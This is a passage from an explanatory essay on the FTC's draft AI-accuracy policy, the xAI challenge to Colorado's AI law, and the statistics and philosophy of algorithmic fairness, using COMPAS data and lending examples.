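The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) argued in its announcement that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because preventing unintended disparities pushes companies to treat people differently by race and sex. One of its officials also repeated the charge that such laws make models produce false results. These objections are separate, because a company could treat two groups differently without stating anything false, or give everyone the same false answer.

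The courts have not ruled on either. On April 27 a judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law or any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The order covers anything that happens until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the state adopting its final rules. Colorado has since replaced the law with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26 (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). As of mid-November, the court's docket showed no request from xAI and no ruling on the merits.

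### The FTC's argument

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Both commissioners voted to publish the draft for comment. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological aims, and that Colorado's law appeared to coerce companies into doing so.

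Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* gives a detailed account of the reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems, so users reasonably expect the most accurate output the system can give, unless the company clearly tells them otherwise.
2. Altering outputs to avoid disparate impact makes them less accurate.
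3. A company that does this without clearly telling users therefore misleads them.
4. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits misleading consumers about things that matter to them.
5. A state law that requires such alterations conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it to that extent.

In the draft, the FTC is concerned only with deliberate design, so ordinary mistakes such as hallucinations, in which a language model invents facts, are not treated as deception. On this theory, steering a model would count whatever the company's motive, including political conviction, public pressure and obedience to state law. A company that quietly trained its chatbot to play down racism should therefore be as liable as one that trained it to exaggerate racism.

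The draft has little legal weight. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that a policy statement is the least binding form of guidance the FTC can issue, and that requesting comments on a draft policy statement is unusual. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Companies may still take notice. Many lenders test their models for disparate impact and adjust them, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) warns them to consider whether the FTC could describe this practice as suppressing accuracy.

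### What users expect

The FTC supports its claim about consumers' expectations with companies' advertising and one developer's finding that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept outputs without checking them. That finding shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think a chatbot is trying to do. People also follow a doctor's advice without checking it, and they expect the doctor to care about more than accuracy.

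Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the draft cites no survey or complaint data, and that its own footnotes quote companies making different promises. xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking" companion that gives unfiltered answers, while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be safe, accurate and secure. Someone who chose Claude for its safety can't complain that it wasn't designed for accuracy alone. But both companies promise something like truth, so this evidence does little to weaken the FTC's case on factual questions.

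Critics have also offered evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of British adults agreed that developers should make and use AI in ways that treat people fairly. This shows what people want, which may not be what they expect, and nobody asked them whether they would accept less accurate answers in exchange. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, observes in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that AI's mistakes are notorious, and that one database lists 1,825 legal decisions involving hallucinations.

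The FTC has a good answer to the point about mistakes. Someone who knows that a bathroom scale is unreliable still doesn't expect the manufacturer to have rigged it. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, calls the distinction between steering and hallucination sensible and wants the FTC to keep it. But Sayyed also objects that the FTC's established policy on deception requires it to find that a company made a particular claim, while the draft assumes that the company did.

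It is also unclear whose expectations count. When a lender buys a scoring tool, the lender is the user, but the tool's output affects applicants. The ACLU points out that the FTC has long treated people like these applicants as consumers too. An applicant may care more about whether the tool complies with discrimination law than whether it predicts her behaviour as accurately as possible.

### Facts, predictions and recommendations

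The most important step is the claim that reducing disparate impact lowers accuracy. Whether this claim is true depends on what the user asked for.

| What the lender asks | What makes the answer accurate | What happens if the developer narrows the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| What share of group B's past borrowers repaid? | The records, if they are correct | Changing a correct figure makes the answer false |
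| How likely is this applicant to repay? | How often people with the same score repay | Inflating scores makes them less accurate, but correcting bad labels makes them more accurate |
| Should I approve this applicant? | Nothing, until the lender says what it is trying to achieve | The advice changes, but no fact or prediction has to |

The FTC is right about the first kind of question. In the earlier example, 40% of group B's past borrowers repaid, and 60% would have if employers had paid both groups the same. If a developer trained a chatbot to answer "60%" when asked how many did repay, the chatbot would be correctly answering a different question. The draft gives an example of this sort, in which a company secretly trains a model to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. However, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found that all but one of the draft's examples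 are hypothetical, and that the exception is an ordinary false advertising case about whether an AI tool could replace customer service staff.

A lender might have 100 applicants from group B, each with a 70% chance of repaying. A default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns, so it breaks even at a repayment chance of about 86% and approves anyone with at least that chance. A software company that wants more of group B to get loans could report their chance as 86%. The lender would approve them expecting to break even, but would lose about 110 times the profit on one repaid loan (70 gained from repayments, 180 lost to defaults). It would be right to feel deceived, even if the company meant well.

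But the company could report 70% and let the lender decide whether to accept that risk for group B, or for everyone. If the lender accepted it, the same 100 people would get loans, and every prediction would be true. (Using a lower threshold for one group raises a legal problem of unequal treatment, not a problem of accuracy.) Disparate impact depends on what people do with a prediction, so they can reduce it without changing the prediction.

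Approving the 100 applicants would make the lender's decisions more accurate in one ordinary sense, because 70 of them would repay and only 30 would default. The lender refuses them because defaults are expensive, and it would be odd to accuse it of suppressing accuracy.

NCLC goes further and argues that removing bias makes systems more accurate. This is true of correcting the strict debt collector's mistaken labels, but not of relabelling people who really did default because of low wages. "Removing bias" covers both, so NCLC's rule is no safer to rely on than the FTC's.

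The ACLU similarly argues that civil rights laws make AI more accurate by requiring companies to think about fairness. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, regardless of their qualifications. The algorithm may have been quite accurate at predicting who would pursue a job, but it didn't measure who could do the job, which an employer might want to know. A user who saw only a list of recommended candidates would probably have assumed they were chosen for their ability to do the job, and might have had a complaint under the FTC's reasoning.

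An employer who asks software for a shortlist of job applicants presumably wants a lawful one, even if the request doesn't mention the law. The ACLU relies on a concession in the draft that users would not expect output that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect. Courts treat discrimination in hiring or lending as conduct rather than protected speech, so the ACLU argues that nobody can be deceived when a tool avoids it. This argument is convincing for software that itself sorts applicants, but less so for a chatbot that answers a factual question, even if the person asking might use the answer to discriminate.

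The FTC's worry about Colorado seems most serious in that last case. The FTC reads the state's original law as requiring companies to avoid outputs that customers could foreseeably use in ways that create a disparate impact. If that meant withholding or changing true answers, users would have reason to object. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception, and a company could avoid many such disparities by changing its advice, warning the customer or correcting its data.

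### Whether disclosure solves the problem

The FTC would allow a company to make its outputs less accurate to reduce a disparity if the company told users clearly and prominently. Steptoe suggests that a company could satisfy both the FTC and a state like Colorado by disclosing that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of users' expectations of accuracy.

If a company can obey both laws by putting a notice on its product, the argument that federal law overrides the state's becomes weaker. As the ACLU explains, a court can find such a conflict if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. The first ground wouldn't apply here. The FTC could still argue the second, but it would have to show that Congress wanted accurate outputs and not just honest descriptions of them.

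A notice can also mislead, since a company that narrowed a gap by correcting bad labels would be making a false statement if it said it had sacrificed accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that requiring companies to describe their aims as ideological would also violate the companies' freedom of speech. They would prefer companies to publish plain facts, such as where the training data came from, or the system prompt, which is the written instructions a developer gives a model before a user's question. Under Trump's July 2025 order, disclosing the system prompt is one way for a federal vendor to be open about ideological judgements. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts.

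Publishing a system prompt would expose a crude instruction to alter the race of historical figures. It would reveal much less about a preference the model learned in training, and the company itself might not know the preference exists.

### Who would judge accuracy

The FTC can argue that it only wants to stop companies from hiding what their products are for, not to decide what is true. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that to enforce the policy, the FTC would have to judge whether a model's output was distorted. They ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its coverage or print a prominent warning. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines.

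The comparison is fair for a chatbot's answers about politics but weaker for a credit score, which a lender can check against later repayments. The FTC already acts against companies that sell landlords inaccurate reports on tenants, and the ACLU approves of that, though it opposes the draft. The ACLU and the FTC both accept that it is legitimate to act against false claims about what a product can do.

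Opposition to the draft also comes from people who share the administration's dislike of state regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that differing state laws threaten to burden companies, and counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending across the country. But it wants the FTC to address only state interference with interstate commerce, not to decide which outputs ideology has distorted. A coalition of civil rights groups, starting from a very different position, also opposed the draft and asked the agency to withdraw it (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026)).

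FDD, by contrast, calls the draft an important step but thinks it misses distortions that no company intended. It wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments, and argues that this would not require anyone to decide whether the content is true. Somebody would still have to decide which governments are hostile and how much reliance calls for a notice. A company that also trained its model to rely less on those outlets would be steering it away from what the collected text contains to make it more accurate.

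## Which gap between groups matters

In the first lending example, the lender approved 56% of group A and 44% of group B, but it made each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. Whether members of group B have a complaint depends on which of these comparisons matters. Someone also chose to compare A with B rather than, say, men with women, and to judge the decisions by who repaid rather than by who ended up in financial trouble.

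### The moral claim behind each measure

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven fairness measures that researchers have proposed, each requiring some figure to be the same for every group. People defend each measure with a moral claim. The table applies seven of the measures to the lender.

| What should be equal | Group A | Group B | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|
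| Selection rate | 56% | 44% | Each group should get its share of a benefit |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | So should people who would not repay |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 20% | A model should not work worse for one group |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 1 | 1 | The two kinds of mistake should have the same relative weight in each group |
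| Share of approved who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% | Approval should be equally good evidence about members of each group |
| Approvals per person who would repay | 0.93 | 1.10 | Selection rates should differ only as much as base rates do |

Group B has a lower selection rate than group A but more approvals per repayer, because the lender approves more people than would repay in B and fewer than would repay in A.

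The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike supports conflicting measures of fairness, because two people can be alike in what they will do or in the score they received. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes that groups' average scores should track their base rates, arguing that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. But airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people think that is the fair way to do it.

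### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made the COMPAS tool, disagreed because they used different kinds of measure. ProPublica compared error rates, while Northpointe compared how often the tool's predictions were right.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

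| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, scored 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |
| Reoffended, scored 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, scored 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| **Base rate of reoffending** | **51.4%** | **39.4%** |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those scored 5 or more who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

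ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe responded that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, and if anything slightly more often correct for Black defendants.

The size of the gap depends on the cutoff score. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica assembled its records also raised the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the shares of higher-risk and lower-risk scores that proved right, but has little effect on overall accuracy or on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's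 main finding still holds.

### Why no imperfect tool could satisfy both

Suppose a group has *N* members and a base rate of *p*. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

1. *pN* people have the outcome, and the model finds a share 1 − FNR of them. It therefore makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct positive predictions.
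2. For every correct positive prediction there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives.
3. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. The exception is a model whose positive predictions are always right, which has no false positives in either group. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017.

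Across all the defendants in ProPublica's data, COMPAS had a PPV of about 61% and a false negative rate of about 37%. If both figures had been the same for Black and white defendants, the formula implies that the false positive rate would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The gap would still have been 16 percentage points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

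The lender faces the same problem. Suppose it wants 80% of approved applicants in each group to repay, and wants to approve 80% of those who would repay.

- Group A: (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 30%
- Group B: (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 13.3%

In group A, it would approve 480 repayers and 120 of the 400 non-repayers. In group B, it would approve 320 repayers and 80 of the 600 non-repayers. In both groups, 80% of the people approved would repay, but a non-repayer in A would be more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in B.

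Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Scores are calibrated within groups if, in each group, *x*% of the people who score *x*% have the outcome. A group's average score then equals its base rate, *p*. If repayers score *r* on average and non-repayers score *s*, then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s* = *p*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*/(1 − *r*). Two groups with the same *r* and *s* must therefore have the same base rate, unless every repayer scores 100% and every non-repayer scores 0%.

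Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a simpler reason. A group's selection rate is FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) × *p*, where *p* is its base rate. If two groups have equal error rates, their selection rates can match only if their base rates do or if the bracket is zero, which means the model approves non-repayers as often as repayers and its predictions are useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches this result and recommends checking the base rates before requiring equal selection rates.

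### Conflicts that a different choice would avoid

These results are sometimes stated too broadly. Calibration by group and equal error rates are compatible, as a researcher's blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), correctly says. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, writes that a calibrated predictor with a single threshold will always give the group with the higher base rate a higher false positive rate, but this is common, not inevitable.

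The lender's first table can show this. Suppose that in group A, 560 people score 85.7% and the other 440 score 27.3%, while in group B, 440 people score 72.7% and the other 560 score 14.3%. Suppose also that each score equals the share of people with that score who would repay. If a default loses twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender sets its threshold at two-thirds. It then makes the same decisions as in the first table, with error rates of 20% in both groups. With a threshold of 80%, it would still approve 560 people in A but nobody in B.

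| Can an imperfect model have both, if base rates are 60% and 40%? | |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity, and equal false positive and false negative rates | No |
| Calibration within groups, and equal average scores for repayers and for non-repayers | No |
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | Only if its predictions are useless |
| Calibration within groups, and equal error rates at one threshold | Yes |
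| Equal selection rates and predictive parity | Yes |

The lender could meet the last of these by approving 400 people in each group, 320 of whom would repay. But it would then refuse 280 of the 600 people in group A who would repay, and only 80 of the 400 in group B.

The conflicts marked "no" are mathematical, so better engineering can remove them only by making the predictions perfect. But they arise only when base rates differ, and base rates depend on which outcome someone chose and how they recorded it. Correcting the strict debt collector's entries raised group B's base rate from 40% to 50%, halving the difference from group A.

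Ben Green and Lily Hu doubt that the theorems are about fairness at all. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that calling fairness impossible because certain statistics are incompatible is "mistaking the map for the territory." They have a point, because the theorems prove only that certain statistics can't all be equal across groups. To conclude that unfairness is inevitable, one must also show that fairness requires each of those statistics to be equal.

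### People, coins and rooms

Hedden argues that fairness requires none of the eleven measures, except possibly calibration within groups. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In this example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

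| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores which room people are in and makes the best predictions anyone could make. It seems perfectly fair to the people in both rooms, yet it violates every measure on Hedden's list except calibration. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a measure, then fairness doesn't require satisfying that measure. The gaps arise because the coins in room B are closer to 50–50, so the algorithm makes more mistakes there. Base rates don't explain the gaps, since they are equal in both rooms.

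Hedden accepts that a gap can still be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, a lender could give everyone in group A a score of 60% and everyone in group B a score of 40%. The scores would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 50% the lender would approve all of group A and none of group B. Sharad Goel similarly warns, in a talk abstract posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions.

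One reply is that people differ from coins in morally important ways. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a borrower's score is based on whether other people with similar files repaid their loans. A reliable borrower whose neighbours often default could object to being scored on their behaviour, and this objection doesn't apply to a correctly labelled coin.

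According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone raise a deeper objection: background injustice can give people reasons to care about unequal performance that would not apply in every possible world. The coins example shows that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but it could still require them between groups with a history like that of Black and white Americans.

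Hedden could answer that the unfairness then lies in society, or in how people use the predictions, and that changing the algorithm may not be the best remedy. He compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. This is sensible advice if the city does cut the tax, but otherwise it offers the drivers less.

Other critics doubt that even calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't think a lack of calibration makes an ordinary hiring process unfairly biased. If so, Hedden's supporters need to explain why algorithms should meet a stricter standard.

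### Whether a score means the same thing for everyone

The usual argument for calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups.

Hu imagines a tool that gives the same score, 8 out of 10, to people in eight equally large groups. Among people with this score, 80% of each race (Black and white) and 80% of each age group (20 and 35) have the predicted outcome, but the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% based on her race alone or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such figures the reference class problem.

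COMPAS had a similar defect. ProPublica found that among defendants with high-risk scores, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who knew only that the scores were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants could overestimate a woman's risk of reoffending.

Researchers can check calibration in many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that such tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when a model makes many predictions, though they can't determine the right probability for one individual. Hu accepts that the tools improve accuracy. But any imperfect model will still be miscalibrated for at least one group, the people it gets wrong.

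This is a convincing objection to the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. It is a weaker objection to using calibration only to check for one kind of mistreatment. In an example from Long, a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. If a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8, a Black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. That is a good reason to check the scores by race, even if we can't learn from the check what Emily's score means.

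### What the mistakes cost

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that predictive parity is mainly about what to believe, while fairness is usually about what to do. She describes a mother who finds a bat in her house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the mother's baby has rabies, but still recommends treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. As with the lender's threshold, what to do depends on how bad each mistake would be.

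Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants. This difference makes it look as if someone had decided that jailing a harmless person matters less when the person is Black. A jury would be discriminating if it convicted white defendants only when it was sure beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not.

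Hellman warns that unequal error ratios can be misleading, because they depend on who comes before the court as well as on how the court weighs mistakes. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court would free nearly all of them. If police arrested only people they had strong evidence against, the same court would convict many more. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to check whether the data are accurate and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice, but do not prove unfairness.

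Long is more sceptical. He imagines a teacher whose B grades are right 80% of the time in each of two class sections. Section 1 has 20 students who deserve an A and 10 who deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. So among students who deserve an A, 10% get a B in section 1 and 40% get one in section 2. Long thinks a student who wrongly got a B in section 2 can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the section, because the teacher used the same rubric for everyone.

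This shows that a gap in error rates isn't always unfair. But it doesn't refute Hellman, because being in section 2 has no effect on anyone's work, whereas race can affect whom police arrest.

Long thinks fairness depends on thresholds, which should reflect how much mistakes harm the people affected. If needlessly detaining someone is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, a court should detain defendants whose risk is above 50%. If detention does twice as much harm to members of one group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs, the threshold for that group should rise to 67%. This reason for separate thresholds doesn't depend on base rates, and it leaves open whether the law allows them. Requiring equal false positive rates would instead change the thresholds regardless of how much harm mistakes do. For example, if a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high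 risk of reoffending, equal false positive rates would require it to set a higher threshold for Black people than for white people.

### Choosing which groups to compare

A model can treat large groups equally while treating smaller groups within them very unequally. Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women in each of two groups, A and B, and approves them as follows.

| | Men | Women | Total |
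|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Half the applicants of each sex and half of those in each group, A and B, get a loan, but women in A and men in B are only a quarter as likely to get one as the other applicants. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for apparent fairness to one group that comes at another's expense.

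Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and auditors can't check them all, so someone has to decide which comparisons matter most. A group's size is a poor guide. People with surnames in the second half of the alphabet are a large group, but a small gap between their approval rate and everyone else's would worry few people unless dividing applicants by surname also divided them by ethnicity.

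It can also be unclear what a group trait such as race includes. One proposed test compares people who are alike in every respect except race. A lender passes if a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same income get the same decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that low income may be part of what it is to be Black in an unequal society, so matching applicants by income would remove part of what the test was meant to examine. Even if one rejects that view of race, matching by income hides the effects of unequal pay, as conditional demographic parity does.

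### Closing a gap by making people worse off

In ProPublica's data, the false positive rates would have been equal if COMPAS had labeled about 318 more white defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk. No Black defendant would have been better off, though some potential victims of crime might have benefited if the change had also labeled more white reoffenders as higher-risk.

The lender could close its gap in predictive parity in the same way, by approving 100 more people in group A who would not repay. The share of approved applicants who repay would then be 72.7% in both groups. Nobody in group B would gain, the lender would lose money, and 100 people in group A would have debts they couldn't pay.

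Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection in a debate about equality in general. If equality matters for its own sake, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. Some egalitarians accept this but say the change is still worse overall. Others conclude that what matters is how badly off people are, and that gaps are useful only for finding this out.

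The objection doesn't apply when closing a gap makes one person worse off but another better off. For example, if a hospital programme has a fixed number of places, giving one to a sicker Black patient may take it from a healthier white patient.

Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that strict equality can require levelling down when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the best possible software has an error rate of 2% for group A and 10% for group B, and that B is a tenth of the population. The overall error rate is 2.8%. Group B's rate can't be lowered, so the only way to equalise the rates is to make the software worse for group A, which raises the overall rate to at least 10%.

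Than also argues that learning from a limited sample produces disparities even where a perfect and fair predictor exists. The bound it gives is weak support for this, because it shows only that, for some data, the expected ratio of the two groups' costs is at least one quarter. Two groups with equal costs have a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound.

Developers can try to rule out pointless harm by accepting only Pareto optimal models, which can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Champion argues that several methods reliably find such models, but that choosing between the methods, and between the models they find, requires further value judgements. Whether this prevents levelling down depends on the goals. If the goals are a low overall error rate and a small gap, a model that is wrong about 10% of both groups is Pareto optimal in Than's situation, because no other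 model without a gap makes fewer mistakes. If the goals are a low error rate for A and a low error rate for B, that model is not Pareto optimal, because the original model is better for A and no worse for B.

Lazar and Stone avoid the objection more directly. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its accuracy for that group could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. Making the model worse for everyone else would not meet this standard. Applying the standard requires a judgement about how much accuracy advantaged groups can reasonably be asked to give up.

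### Harms that error rates miss

Suppose photo-labelling software mislabels 1% of people in each of two groups. It mistakes people in the first group for statues and people in the second for animals. The error rates are equal, but the mistakes are much more insulting to the second group, particularly if racists have long compared its members to animals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes real cases of such representational harm. Safiya Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to return a result related to an arrest record. Sweeney's figure measures a gap, but we can't explain why that gap is worse than a similar one in results about gardening without knowing about the stereotype that links Black people with crime. Some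 scholars would object to results like those Noble found even if they accurately reflected how many women of each race worked in pornography.

Error rates can also miss how much a decision helps or hurts people. Two lenders could approve the same applicants and have the same error rates, even if one charged 5% interest and the other 30%. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups.

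## What makes an unintended disparity wrong, and what can justify it

A lender that approves fewer people from group B than from group A may not have wronged anyone. A disparity, a disadvantage, a harm and a wrong are different, as four cases show.

- A company hands out blue and green badges at random, and 60% of women but only 40% of men happen to get a blue one. This is a disparity, but nothing depends on the colour, so it disadvantages nobody.
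- Lippert-Rasmussen imagines language tests that keep many immigrants out of university humanities courses. They study law, medicine or engineering instead, and end up better off than other people. The tests put them at a disadvantage in one respect but don't harm them overall.
- A flood destroys the only bridge to a mostly immigrant district, and the residents lose a month's wages. They suffer a harm, but nobody has wronged them.
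- In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a man fires a woman because he dislikes women. She finds a better-paid job and never learns his reason. Many people think he wronged her, even though she is better off.

In the last case, the wrong seems to lie in the man's attitude. If an unintended disparity is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason, and philosophers disagree about what that reason is.

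### A running test for forest firefighters

In 1995 Tawney Meiorin lost her job as a forest firefighter in British Columbia because she took 49.4 seconds too long to run 2.5 kilometres, according to the Canadian HR Reporter. The run was part of a fitness test that applied to everyone, but women had more difficulty passing it because of physiological differences. This was the issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999).

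The province's appeal court had found the standard necessary for safe and efficient work. According to the law firm Emond Harnden, the court also worried about "reverse discrimination" against men who could meet a lower standard set for women but not the men's standard. But Sheppard reports in *Of Forest Fires and Systemic Discrimination* that the Supreme Court ruled the government had not shown the standard to be reasonably necessary, and ordered Meiorin's reinstatement.

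The appeal court's worry arises only if men and women face different standards. If slower runners can do the job safely, the government can lower the standard for everyone. If they can't, lowering it only for women would put fire crews at risk.

But a needless test also excludes slow men, so there has to be some further reason to think that it wrongs women in particular.

### Harm to people who are already worse off

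One answer is that a needless test does more harm when it falls on people whose lives are already going badly. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) bases the wrongness of discrimination on people's welfare, what they deserve, and priority for the worse off, which means that the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. Thomsen's *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* (2015) also argues that harm best explains why indirect discrimination is wrong.

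Excluding women who fail the running test is worse than excluding men who fail it if the women have fewer other ways to earn a good living. A slow man with equally poor prospects would have just as strong a complaint. On this view, sex matters mainly as evidence of who is badly off.

A gap between group averages can be misleading. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines replacing one rule with another that lowers men's average benefit from 110 to 100 and raises women's from 111 to 120. Men's average falls only because the best-off 5% drop from 490 to 100, while the other 95% rise from 90 to 100. Someone who cares most about badly off people might prefer the new rule, even though it widens the gap between the sexes' averages.

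Whether a policy disadvantages a group also depends on what the group's position is compared with. In another of Lippert-Rasmussen's examples, a company can hire 400 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers, or 180 of each. The first policy disadvantages Spanish speakers compared with English speakers, but it gives jobs to 20 more Spanish speakers than the second. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore denies that indirect discrimination is unjust in itself.

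One objection in the encyclopedia is that a single employer may contribute so little to inequality between groups that ending its practice would make no difference. This is a good objection if the harm is women's lower position in society, but losing her job also substantially harmed Meiorin herself.

The case is harder if Meiorin immediately finds a better job. On the harm account, she then has little to complain about, though many people would still think it was unfair to hold her to a needless test. Lippert-Rasmussen could reply that nobody acted from contempt, so once the harm is gone there is nothing to object to. That reply seems more plausible here than in the case of the man who dislikes women.

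### Failing to treat people as equals

Moreau argues in *Indirect Discrimination* that unintended discrimination wrongs people in the same way as intended discrimination, by failing to treat them as equals. This can happen in three ways.

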